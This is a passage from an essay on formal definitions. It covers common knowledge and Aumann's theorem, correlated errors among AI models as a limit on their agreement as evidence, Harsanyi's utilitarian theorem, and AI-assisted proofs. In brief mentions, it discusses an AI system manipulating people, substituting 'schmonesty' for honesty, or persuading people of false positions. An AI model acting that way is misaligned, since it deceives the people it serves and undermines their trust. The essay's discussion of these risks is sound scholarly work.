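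If they announce their answers, the disagreement disappears. By saying "1/3", B makes it public that the number is not 4. If the number were 3, A would now say 0, so when A says "1/2" again, B rules out 3 and moves to 1/2 as well. In 1982, John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed how exchanges of this kind lead to agreement. Other economists used Aumann's theorem to prove that, under similar conditions, people would never trade purely to speculate.

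Real people do disagree openly, and they do speculate. One explanation is that their opinions, or the ways they form them, are not common knowledge, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that this accounts for disagreement in general. Another is that people start from different priors. The main argument for a common prior is that only different information should lead people to different probabilities, but a critic can reply that this merely restates the assumption. There is now also a proof of the theorem in Lean, and in the comments on *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, Aaronson asked what anyone had learned from it, since people had known for half a century that the theorem depends on a common prior. A commenter replied that the two people need only agree on the probability of the event given the meet cell. The proof above shows this, since it uses the prior nowhere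 else.

The coordinated attack problem shows more clearly what the definition added, because people had already solved the problem without it. Two generals are camped on either side of an enemy. They will win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone will lose. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. Suppose some plan ensured a joint attack after a certain number of messages had arrived. Whoever sent the last message would attack without knowing whether it had arrived. Since the plan never lets one general attack alone, the other would have to attack even if the last message had not arrived, so that message was unnecessary. The same argument removes each earlier message until none are left. No such plan can exist, because without any messages the second general would never have heard of it.

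In 1979 the computer scientists Yemini and Cohen proved the result and complained that such proofs were cumbersome without formal tools for reasoning about protocols. Halpern and Moses explained it in two steps. First, under any plan that works, the attack is common knowledge between the generals when it happens, because each knows that the other is attacking, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Second, unreliable messages cannot create common knowledge. If a fact is common knowledge after some messages have arrived, it would have been common knowledge at that time even if no messages had arrived. The generals therefore never attack.

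This applies to much more than generals. Common knowledge has to begin for everyone at the same moment, so computers that cannot be guaranteed to act simultaneously cannot acquire it by exchanging messages. Halpern and Moses then defined weaker states that real networks can reach, for actions that need to happen only eventually or within some fixed time of each other. A single definition thus explained an old result, generalized it and led to new concepts, which is the kind of fruitfulness Carnap wanted from an explication.

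Ariel Rubinstein brought the problem into economics in 1989 with the electronic mail game. In a variant by Stephen Morris, a coin toss decides which of two games Row and Column will play. In both games, a player who chooses option A gets 0. In the first game, a player who chooses option B always loses 2. In the second, each player gains 1 if both choose B, but a player who chooses B alone loses 2. Only Row sees the result of the toss. If it selects the second game, Row's computer automatically emails Column's, which automatically replies, and so on until a message gets lost. Each player then learns only how many messages their own computer sent.

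Rational players choose A however many messages get through. If Row's computer has sent nothing, Row knows that they are playing the first game and chooses A. If Column's computer has sent nothing, they are most likely playing the first game, so B is too risky for Column. If Row's computer has sent one message and received no answer, it is more likely that the message was lost than that the reply was, so Column has probably sent nothing and will choose A. Row should then choose A too. The same reasoning extends to any number of messages. After a thousand messages, both players know that they are playing the second game and have many levels of knowledge about each other's knowledge, but they still cannot rationally choose B, as they could if they had common knowledge of the game.

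Some philosophers conclude that coordination depends on common knowledge. Lederman suggests that one could equally conclude that the proof's theory of rationality is wrong, since it seems absurd to refuse to cooperate after a thousand messages. The result also requires that the number of messages have no fixed limit. Rubinstein noticed that players can rationally choose B if there is a limit, as there always is in practice. Dov Monderer and Dov Samet showed that a state weaker than common knowledge, in which people assign high probability to a fact and to one another's doing so, can allow coordination after finitely many messages.

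### Who had read whom

Equivalent definitions are stronger evidence when the people who arrived at them did not learn from one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Schiffer, Aumann and the philosopher Gilbert Harman defined common knowledge independently. Cubitt and Sugden also write that other theorists formulated it "later and independently" of Lewis. The citations only partly support these claims of independence.

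Friedell's work is good evidence of independent discovery because hardly anyone noticed it. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* credited Lewis with the first explicit analysis. The current version's *Notes to Common Knowledge* thanks three colleagues for pointing out Friedell's work. If a survey of the subject could miss his paper, Aumann probably had not built on it, although he and Friedell both used sets of possible states.

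Harman, however, did not work independently of Schiffer. He reviewed Schiffer's book *Meaning* in 1974, three years before he published his own definition, and Lederman cites a page of that review alongside the definition. Barwise then built his fixed-point account on Harman's definition.

Halpern and Moses contributed new theorems and a new use for common knowledge, but they did not discover the concept independently. They cite Aumann on their second page. They also cite the psychologists Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall, who had written about Lewis's theory in 1981, and they took a version of a well-known puzzle about common knowledge from Barwise. Computer science also had an earlier source, since John McCarthy showed in 1978 why the concept matters for artificial intelligence, according to *Common Knowledge, Regained* (2023).

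It is harder to be sure that Lewis and Aumann worked independently. Both used the term "common knowledge", but they could have chosen it separately because it is an ordinary English phrase. Borrowing seems unlikely because Aumann's definition has so little in common with Lewis's, and includes neither the reasons nor the state of affairs indicating something that Lewis relied on. Both had a background in game theory, where Thomas Schelling in 1960 and John Harsanyi in 1967–68 had argued that something like common knowledge was needed to explain what people infer about each other. Lewis developed Schelling's ideas about coordination, and Aumann's article lists "Harsanyi doctrine" among its keywords. Schiffer also shared a source with Halpern and Moses, Jaakko Hintikka's 1962 work on the logic of knowledge.

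The best evidence for convergence therefore comes from two pairs, Friedell and Aumann, and Schiffer and Aumann. In each pair, the definitions are equivalent under the standard rules and the two seem to have worked separately. Halpern and Moses's definition is also equivalent to Aumann's, but they had read him. Lewis and Aumann probably worked separately, but their definitions are not equivalent. Two or three people found the same structure within about a decade, with some shared background, and others then adopted and extended it, so it is too simple to say that three fields converged.

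### Whether people ever have common knowledge

Halpern and Moses had already concluded that, strictly speaking, practical computer networks cannot attain common knowledge. Lederman (2017), in *Uncommon Knowledge*, argues that people can't either, even about something plainly in front of them.

Two ideal reasoners, Roman and Columba, are on a game show. They can see each other and a toy sailboat with a mast 300 cm tall, and they win money if both press a button when the mast is taller than 100 cm. It obviously is, and this fact is clearly public between them. But eyesight varies a little. If the mast looks 300 cm tall to Roman, then for all he knows it looks 3% shorter, 291 cm, to Columba. If it did, then for all she knew it would look 3% shorter again to him. After 37 such steps the height is 300 × 0.97³⁷, or about 97 cm. So at the 38th level of one knowing that the other knows, they no longer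 know that the mast is taller than 100 cm, which means this public fact isn't common knowledge.

Even if Roman and Columba reason perfectly and each knows their own mind completely, they lack common knowledge, only because neither knows exactly how things look to the other. Almost everything people learn by looking and listening is inexact in this way, so Lederman suspects that nobody ever has common knowledge of anything. The argument does not depend on the familiar complaint that finite minds cannot hold infinitely many beliefs. Lederman rejects that complaint, because anyone who knows there are no unicorns also knows there are not exactly seven, or eight, or any other number.

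Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, accept that the hierarchy fails here but argue that Lewis's definition still holds. Roman cannot rule out that the mast is 291 cm tall, but this does not give him a reason to believe it is. Each step of Lederman's argument adds another possibility that someone cannot rule out, and a long chain of these never becomes a reason to believe the mast is short. The open view of the stage gives both players reason to believe the mast is taller than 100 cm, reason to believe the other has such a reason, and so on at every level.

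If they are right, the definition that differs most from the others best matches the informal concept. The weak point in their argument is that they assume without argument that the shared view of the stage meets Lewis's conditions, and someone who doubts that people share their surroundings in the required sense will doubt this too. They also built their formal model for this one case and do not offer it as a general theory of reasons.

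The history of common knowledge supports the claim that different fields converged on the same structure. The hierarchy, the meet and the greatest fixed point all define it under standard rules, and researchers in several fields have proved substantial results about it. The history gives much weaker support to the claim that people have this structure when something is out in the open between them. Heal's diners may only have reasons of the kind Lewis described, in which case the theorems about common knowledge do not directly apply to them, and Strawson could say that the formal work had changed the subject. But Lederman uses the same definition as the people he disagrees with, and it is exact enough for him to identify the level of the hierarchy at which Roman and Columba's knowledge stops.

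## Whether agreement among AI systems counts as convergence

Friedell, Schiffer and Aumann seem to have reached equivalent definitions of common knowledge without reading one another, which is some evidence that they found a real structure. Someone could easily repeat the exercise with AI systems by asking ten models to define agency and checking how many of the definitions are equivalent. The strength of this evidence would depend on how independently the models work.

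In *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest post for the research organization Forethought, Bentham's Bulldog proposes training several AI systems and trusting them on the philosophical subjects where they converge, since nobody can check their conclusions directly. Human philosophers would grade the systems on the quality of their reasoning, without marking them down for unwelcome conclusions. The best systems would grade the next generation, and so on. This can work only if recognizing good philosophy is easier than producing it. Bentham's Bulldog would also combine this method with others, such as Carl Shulman's plan to select ways of reasoning by how well they do on checkable questions.

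Bentham's Bulldog raises two doubts about the proposal. An ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might be equally good philosophers and never agree. Reflection might also make a system's beliefs more consistent without correcting a bad starting point. The second problem is worse, because people would notice if the systems failed to converge, whereas systems that share a bad starting point could agree with one another and their agreement would look like success.

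### The arithmetic of a shared source

Suppose independent researchers would converge on a definition with probability 0.6 if it is good and 0.05 if it is bad. Their convergence is then 12 times as likely if the definition is good, so someone who began at even odds would end up about 92% confident that it is.

Now suppose a shared source, such as a textbook, has a 0.8 chance of making them agree on the definition whether it is good or bad. The probability of agreement is then 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92 for a good definition and 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.81 for a bad one. The ratio falls to about 1.14, and the same person is now 53% confident.

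| Chance that a shared source forces agreement | Ratio in favor of a good definition |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12 |
| 0.1 | 4.4 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.8 | 1.14 |

These probabilities are only illustrative, but they show that even a small risk of a shared source greatly weakens agreement as evidence. A one-in-ten chance of a shared source nearly triples the probability of agreement on a bad definition, from 0.05 to 0.145. Failure to converge still counts against the definition by a ratio of 0.95 to 0.4, as it would among independent researchers, because it shows that no shared source forced the parties to agree.

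A shared source may also be right. Current models would probably all define common knowledge as the endless hierarchy, because that definition is in their training data. The definition is good, but their agreement would add nothing to the evidence people already had for it.

### Shared errors

Two models that both answer a question correctly will agree however they were trained, so their agreement is more revealing when both are wrong. Kim, Garg and colleagues examined multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). One leaderboard had 71 models and 14,042 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models and usually more options,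 the figure was 42% against a chance rate of 12.7%. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

Random choice is a low bar, because a tempting wrong answer would attract independent people too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, compared models with people. Nine models from seven developers judged whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither, for a thousand pairs of sentences. A hundred people had labeled each pair, and Kohli counted their most common answer as correct. He then estimated how many independent voters the panel was worth, using the formula

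n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

where k is the number of voters and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine models and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth 2.2 independent voters. Across three datasets, the models were worth between 2.2 and 2.5, while simulated panels of ten people were worth between 4.0 and 5.8. Adding models barely helps, because at this correlation the formula can never exceed 1/r, or about 2.6. Difficult items explained little of the panel's shortfall in accuracy, and asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

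The problem persists in newer models. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses to a prompt. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so the three together provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. The cause is unclear. Hossain and colleagues found that one common kind of preference training slightly reduced the correlation in smaller models.

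When Hossain and colleagues added five small open models to six leading ones, the panel became equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, up from 1.9, because the two groups made different mistakes. But the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time, and a majority vote of GPT, Claude and Grok alone was still more accurate on this test. Adding small models might help even less with definitions, since a model too weak to construct a workable definition can't corroborate another model's.

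### Similar answers to open-ended questions

Agreement should be less likely to arise by chance when AI systems write a definition than when they choose among three options, so it should also be more informative. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, 50 times each. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the lists. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 71% to 82%. When the models were asked for a metaphor about time, most answers compared time to a river.

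These scores mean little without a baseline, and the only one Jiang and colleagues gave was the similarity between answers to unrelated requests, about 0.1. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that two answers to the same request typically score about 0.7 even when they express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Some of the effect remained, since pairs of answers in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs that expressed different ideas. In a new test with 15 more recent models, 80.5% of the answers about time still mentioned a river. But people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and neither study measured how often they do so now.

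*We're Different, We're the Same* (Wenger and Kenett, 2025) compared models with people, though the models are now old. Seven models from different makers and 102 people listed creative uses for objects such as a fork or a book. Individually, the models were about as original as the people, but the models' answers were more alike. On a scale where 0 means the same content, the average distance was 0.738 between two people's answers and 0.459 between two models' answers. Counting only one-word answers, to exclude similarities of style, narrowed the gap, with averages of 0.850 for people and 0.708 for models.

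The study closest to the problem of defining a concept is about the legal use of "reasonable". Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked 26 models and about 250 people for the reasonable amount of 25 things, such as the notice a landlord should give before entering a home. The models' answers broadly tracked people's but usually varied less. Most models gave 24 hours for the landlord's notice, as if a vague standard were a fixed rule. The models' answers clustered around 5% for the share of profits a car maker should spend on extra safety features, while people's median answer was 15%. The models' agreement on that question was a poor guide to what people find reasonable.

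David Freeborn, a professor at Northeastern University's London campus, gave several models a 2020 survey of professional philosophers. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* reports that the models often agreed with each other on questions that divide philosophers, and that they favored vegetarian or vegan diets more than philosophers do. The models might have converged on truths that philosophers have missed, but given the measurements of shared errors, a common source is a more likely explanation.

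Some of the similarity also has a more favorable explanation. As Quanta Magazine reports, models can develop similar internal representations even when one learns from text and another from images, and four researchers at MIT argued in 2024 that this is not a coincidence. Dogs are the common cause of photographs of dogs and sentences about dogs, and one would hope for agreement that comes from the world itself. With deception, however, much of what the training data share is how people talk about it. Agreement among models would then be evidence about how people use the word, which bears on a definition's faithfulness, but weaker evidence of its fruitfulness.

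### Making agreement more informative

Training a model on text that excludes the relevant literature could restore some independence. Researchers could remove everything written about common knowledge since the 1960s, give the model the two generals problem, and see whether it arrives at something equivalent to Aumann's definition. Because the answer is known, this would test the method before anyone relied on it to study agency. The filtering would be difficult, since the idea also appears in puzzles and casual remarks that never use the term. Models trained only on text from before a certain date avoid this problem but have much less to learn from.

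An easier approach is to vary the starting problem. One system could work on when a company is responsible for a decision, another on predicting how animals behave, and a third on which programs in a simulation pursue goals. None of the requests would mention agency. If the systems' definitions turned out to be equivalent, the wording of the requests could not explain it, although common training still might. Formal definitions are easier to compare than metaphors because a proof can settle whether two of them are equivalent, without anyone choosing a similarity threshold. Researchers would need to fix the background assumptions in advance, since even the standard definitions of common knowledge are equivalent only under certain rules.

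Human teams could also work on the same problem without using AI or seeing the machines' definitions. Kohli leaves open whether panels that mix people and models would be more independent. The human teams may need supervision to keep to these conditions, because when Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, they suspected that language models had written most of them. People share textbooks too, so using human teams would reduce the dependence but not remove it.

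Researchers could also measure the dependence directly. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to find the mistakes that models share. For definitions, researchers could choose concepts with an attractive but faulty formalization, like the definition of lying that left out the listener, and count how often models converge on the faulty version. This would estimate the probability of agreement on a bad definition, which was 0.81 in the example above. The faults would have to be unpublished, since models may have been trained on refutations of published ones.

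Even a good design might not restore much of the evidence. Reducing the chance of a shared source from 0.8 to 0.2 would raise the ratio in the example from 1.14 to 2.8, still far below 12.

### Extending concepts as people would

The proposal assumes that there is a right answer for AI systems to converge on. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes here only for himself, doubts this for at least part of philosophy in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*. He describes philosophy as partly a way of extending concepts from familiar cases to unfamiliar ones. Sometimes no extension may be objectively correct, and people may still care a great deal which one AI systems adopt. He therefore wants AI systems to do "human-like philosophy", extending concepts in ways that people would endorse on reflection.

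Carlsmith's main example is manipulation. An AI system that predicts people's reactions far better than any human can will face new questions about which ways of influencing them are acceptable. It can't always settle these questions by asking people, because the situation may be too complicated to explain, or their answers may reverse depending on how the system describes it. The system then has to extend the concept of manipulation on its own, and Carlsmith thinks that systematic mistakes could be catastrophic.

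He also imagines an AI system guided by "schmonesty", a concept that mostly overlaps with honesty but differs in unusual cases. Ten systems could independently reach the same exact definition of schmonesty without having defined honesty. In Strawson's terms, they would all have changed the subject in the same way. If Carlsmith is right, agreement among AI systems would not be enough to show that they had defined a concept like honesty, even if they were perfectly independent.

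Independence from human writing could even be a disadvantage. If a model has never read what people wrote about honesty, its conclusions are more independent evidence, but it has also had less chance to learn how people would extend the concept. This matters less for the concept of common knowledge, where much of the work is mathematical. Carlsmith allows that all rational beings may be more likely to converge in science and mathematics than in ethics.

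Bentham's Bulldog replies that if the truth about some subject depends on what people would value under certain conditions, it should be easier for AI systems to discover, because one can check what people would value. Carlsmith accepts that sufficiently advanced systems will know how people would extend a concept, but is more concerned about whether the systems will choose to extend it that way. The manipulation example also suggests that checking will be hardest where it matters most. Carlsmith also concedes that different people might refine the same concept differently even after reflection, so someone has to decide whose reflection counts.

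For concepts of this kind, agreement among AI systems is at best indirect evidence of what people would endorse, and someone has to compare it with people's actual judgments. In Kohli's experiment, a model's answer counted as wrong when it differed from the most common human answer. All nine models agreed on 319 of the thousand sentence pairs, and on 29 of those, about 9%, their shared answer was wrong. If the models' errors had been independent, this would have happened about 0.02% of the time.

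## What a theorem shows about a formal definition

A proof is equally good evidence no matter who found it or what they had read, unlike agreement among AI systems. But it is evidence only about its terms as it defines them. For example, in 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem that he took to support utilitarianism, the view that one outcome is better than another exactly when it contains more total well-being. The mathematics is no longer in doubt, but philosophers and economists have argued since the 1970s about whether the theorem is about well-being at all.

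### Harsanyi's theorem

The theorem builds on expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern put on an axiomatic footing in 1944. The theory compares prospects, which give chances of various outcomes. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, state four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, at least one is at least as good as the other.
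- Transitivity: if prospect A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if one prospect is better than another, it remains better after one mixes the same chance of a third prospect into both.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse.

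If these hold, one can give every outcome a number, its utility, so that the better prospect always has the higher expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities. Comparisons with gambles determine these numbers. Suppose someone likes bananas best and coconuts least, and we give these utilities of 1 and 0. If a strawberry is as good for them as a 70% chance of a banana and a 30% chance of a coconut, its utility is 0.7. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary, as on a temperature scale, but it fixes all the other numbers.

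Harsanyi applied the axioms both to what each person prefers and to what is better overall. (Later writers often replace a person's preferences with what is good for that person, which leaves the mathematics unchanged.) He connected the two with a Pareto condition. In its strong form, if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. The theorem states that overall utility is then a weighted sum of individual utilities,

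U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

with every weight positive.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain why with two people, Ann and Bob, who both like bananas best and coconuts least. Let overall utility be 1 if both get bananas and 0 if both get coconuts. Let it be w if Ann gets a banana and Bob a coconut, and v if Ann gets a coconut and Bob a banana. Ann's utility for an apple is a, and Bob's for a strawberry is s. The problem is to find x, the overall utility of giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry.

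Suppose first that Bob gets a coconut whatever happens. By the Pareto condition, overall goodness then depends only on how things go for Ann. An apple is as good for her as a banana with probability *a*, so an apple for Ann and a coconut for Bob have overall utility *aw*. By the same reasoning, a coconut for Ann and a strawberry for Bob have overall utility *sv*.

Now compare two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob the strawberry, and tails gives them both coconuts. In the second, heads gives Ann the apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob the strawberry. Ann has an even chance of her apple in both tosses, and Bob has an even chance of his strawberry, so by the Pareto condition the tosses are equally good. Their expected utilities are therefore equal:

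x/2 = aw/2 + sv/2

and so x = aw + sv. An egalitarian might object to this step, because the second toss always leaves one person with a coconut while the other gets something better, and the Pareto condition does not allow that to matter.

The argument also assumes that every combination of fruit is possible. Harsanyi's own proof needed a similar assumption but did not state it. The philosopher Michael Resnik pointed this out in 1983, and Harsanyi made the assumption explicit only in 1992. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) describes the fault in the original proof as a mistake that prompted a variety of new proofs. A proof assistant would have rejected the proof without the missing assumption. *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (2026), which formalizes a different part of decision theory, uses Lean to list the axioms behind each theorem,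 so that readers can check whether it relies on anything unstated.

### Whether utility measures welfare

The economist Amartya Sen objected in 1976 that Harsanyi's utilities only represent preferences over gambles. Nothing in the axioms makes these utilities proportional to amounts of welfare. Weymark (1991) developed the objection in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*.

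Suppose that welfare does come in amounts, and that each person's utility is the square root of their welfare.

| Welfare of two people | Sum of utilities | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 4 and 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 8 |
| 16 and 0 | 4 + 0 = 4 | 16 |

A utilitarian has to say that 16 and 0 is much better than 4 and 4. But Harsanyi's conditions all hold if the two distributions are equally good. For each person, an even chance of 16 or 0 has an expected utility of 2, the same as 4 for certain. So tossing a coin for the 16 is as good for each person as getting 4, and by the Pareto condition it is as good overall. If it doesn't matter which of them gets the 16, then 16 and 0 is as good as 4 and 4. The view that ranks them this way is prioritarianism, which gives more weight to gains for people who are worse off. It satisfies every premise of a theorem that was supposed to support utilitarianism.

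Harsanyi never really answered this. He replied that someone who accepted his formula but refused to call the numbers welfare was engaged in a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". Sen imagined a conversation in which his side says its welfare numbers come from introspection. Greaves (2017), in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, quotes both and puts the charge in Strawson's words. If Harsanyi merely decided to call his utilities "well-being", the critics can say he was "changing the subject".

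The philosopher John Broome identified Bernoulli's hypothesis as the premise that would close the gap. It states that one prospect is at least as good for a person as another exactly when it gives them at least as much expected well-being. If it is true, utility and well-being differ only in their zero and their unit, so the square-root case cannot arise. But the hypothesis also implies that an even chance of doubling one's well-being or losing all of it is just as good as keeping what one has, and Broome conceded that this looks implausible. He suggested that people may have no prior concept of amounts of well-being, only of better and worse. Bernoulli's hypothesis could then define the amounts, and "16" would have no meaning without that definition.

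Greaves defends a similar view with an example about boxes. Movers can tell which of two cubes is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the width, twice the area of each face or twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. Someone who chooses volume has not changed the subject, as long as everything that was clearly true or clearly false before stays that way. This requirement is stricter than Carnap's similarity, which let biologists stop counting whales as fish. Greaves tentatively concludes that "well-being" was indeterminate in this way before decision theory. If so, Harsanyi gave the word a more definite meaning and then showed that, given his axioms, a weighted form of utilitarianism is true.

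Her defense depends on how much people had already settled about amounts of well-being. She grants that people compare differences in well-being, since everyone agrees that a hundred dollars usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Health economists also measure amounts by asking how many years in a poor state of health are worth one year in a good one, which assumes that the well-being in a life is the sum of the well-being at each time. They also ask how many people one would have to help in one way to match helping someone in another, but this assumes that well-being adds across people, which is what Harsanyi wanted to justify. A more general method is to ask which changes are better than others. If people's judgments about changes already fix a scale, Sen's question has a real answer, and that answer could be a square root.

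Fleurbaey and Mongin (2016), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, responded to Sen mathematically, by adding assumptions that made the conclusion concern welfare. Greaves, who had seen a draft, was not persuaded. In her view, a new symbol for "true" well-being is uninterpreted mathematics unless the word already has a definite meaning for it to express. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, granted that Broome and Mathias Risse had noticed a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had overlooked, but rejected their proposal for rescuing Harsanyi.

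In 2017 Greaves still described the critics' view as dominant. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk take a middle position. They say Sen is right if well-being already comes in amounts, because Harsanyi then needs a further premise. If it doesn't, they think people could define the amounts in a way that makes utilitarianism true. The disagreement is now mostly about what "well-being" means, which another theorem about gambles can't resolve.

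The theorem also cannot show that Ann and Bob count equally, because multiplying all of Ann's utilities by ten changes none of her choices between gambles. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) notes that applied economists routinely average people's utilities with equal weights, which is consistent with the theorem but does not follow from it. Adding a principle of impartiality, under which it makes no difference who has which level of well-being, puts everyone on the same scale. But this works only if it makes sense to compare one person's well-being with another's.

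### Uniqueness and impossibility

Even someone who sides with Sen can learn from the theorem that Harsanyi's conditions are consistent, unlike Gödel's original axioms for a God-like being, because any sum with positive weights satisfies them. Nothing else does, so anyone who wants a different formula has to reject at least one condition. Similarly, if an AI system proposed a definition of deception and proved that only that definition meets five stated conditions, critics would have to say which of the five they reject.

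Like Aumann's agreement theorem about common knowledge, the theorem also has a consequence that few people would have guessed. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that it links attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality. If it is better for a person to have a moderate amount of welfare than to gamble it at double or nothing, then it is also better overall to divide welfare equally than to give one person everything. If such gambles are neither better nor worse for the person, utilitarianism follows. This holds whether or not Harsanyi was justified in using the word "well-being".

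The result also holds approximately when the conditions are slightly wrong, as one would expect them to be in a simplified model. In *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, Nascimento (2025) proves that if a group's utility function violates the Pareto conditions by at most ε, it lies within ε/2 of a weighted sum of individual utilities.

Other theorems show that no definition can meet a set of conditions. The most famous is by the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no rule for combining individual rankings into a group ranking satisfies a short list of conditions that each look reasonable. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved several such results about populations of different sizes. *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* includes a simple example that uses two conditions:

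- Quantity: for any number of people at one level of welfare, some larger number of people one small step lower is at least as good.
- Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare and is better off than anyone in the second, then the first is better.

Suppose 1,000 people live at level 10, and doubling the population compensates for each drop of one level. After eight drops there are 256,000 people at level 2, a population at least as good as the original. By the second condition, 256,000 people at level 3 are better still. A large enough population with lives barely worth living is therefore better than a small population that is very well off. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the repugnant conclusion. Avoiding it requires giving up one of the conditions or the assumption that "at least as good as" is transitive.

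Some philosophers also escape the proof by rejecting an assumption hidden in the numbering of the levels. They deny that a finite series of small steps leads from a wonderful life to a barely tolerable one. Spears and Budolfson, in *Repugnant conclusions*, found that researchers had used several formal definitions of the repugnant conclusion, each covering only some of the cases that deserve the name. On their broader understanding, every candidate method of ranking populations in economics implies some repugnant conclusion, so implying one is a weak reason to reject a particular method.

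### Proofs by AI systems

Most of these proofs are easy for a mathematician. The hard part is finding conditions that are interesting to combine, and AI systems can try combinations much faster than people. One advocate of using them this way asked Claude for new impossibility proofs in three sessions. The first proof showed that uncertainty about which moral theory is right does not avoid Arrhenius's results, which the advocate thought was obvious. The second proof's result followed almost entirely from its definition of one term. The third, about how an aligned AI agent should behave, was a special case of a theorem that Sen had published in 1970.

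A commenter who knew the field noticed that the first proof introduced an axiom it never used, and that the second had "e.g." in the formal statement of an axiom. The commenter had found language models surprisingly bad at formal philosophy, even the parts closest to mathematics, and guessed that they had been trained on too much bad philosophical reasoning. The advocate also worried that an AI system might prove that five conditions conflict but be bad at judging which to give up, and that training models to do philosophy could make them better at persuading people of false positions.

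A much longer session with GPT-6 Astra produced an important result about fair representation. In these elections, each voter approves of as many candidates as they like, and a fixed number win seats. With 100 voters and 10 seats, every 10 voters are entitled to one seat, so a group of 30 can claim three. A committee is in the *core* if no group can fill its share of the seats with candidates such that every member of the group approves of more of them than of the committee's members. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness*, wrote that every known voting rule sometimes chooses a committee outside the core, and that nobody knew whether a committee in the core always exists. Becker, Greger and Peters (2026), in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, proved that one always does.

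In the proof, each voter has one dollar to spend on winning candidates they approve of, and must keep a reserve at least as large as their largest payment. In the example, no winner may receive more than $10, and the supporters of any losing candidate must together hold less than $10 in reserve. If such payments exist, the committee is in the core. Suppose that 30 voters would all do better with some other set of three candidates. Imagine that, for each candidate they approve of in that set, each voter pays their usual amount if the candidate won and their whole reserve if the candidate lost. Every voter gains more approved candidates than they give up, and a reserve is at least as large as any payment, so each voter pays at least $1 and the group at least $30. But no candidate receives more than $10, and the losing ones receive less, so the total is under $30, which is a contradiction.

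The remaining step is to show that some committee always has such payments. Astra found a voting rule that chooses the committee and the payments together, and favors spreading each voter's dollar as evenly as possible. Becker and colleagues call the quantity it maximizes "harmonic entropy". If the supporters of a losing candidate held $10 or more in reserve, replacing a winner with that candidate would increase this quantity, so it could not have been at its maximum. The three researchers first looked for an approximate result, and arrived at the rule by repeatedly asking Astra for something better. They then rewrote the proofs for human readers. Lean has checked the main existence theorem. GPT-5.5 wrote the Lean version of some of the smaller cases in an earlier paper by the same three, *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* (2026), working autonomously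 for about ten hours.

Harmonic entropy is a new formal concept in the study of fairness, which makes it closer to a philosophical framework than the code in the Unique Games proof. But people had already defined the core in 2017, and Becker and colleagues told Astra to aim for a stronger version of it. The theorem shows that elections can always satisfy the core. That is a good reason to take the core seriously, but it doesn't establish that the core is what people mean by fair representation. Becker and colleagues also leave open how far their conditions single out Astra's rule, so the rule does not yet have the kind of support that Harsanyi's theorem gives to weighted sums.

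Machine checking does not remove this limit. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) proves von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem in Lean, then defines an AI system with aligned preferences as one that obeys the axioms, respects clear human preferences and avoids catastrophic outcomes. It offers "machine-checked guarantees" about alignment. Lean can verify what follows from the definition, but people still have to decide which preferences are clear and which outcomes are catastrophic, and those are the parts they disagree about.

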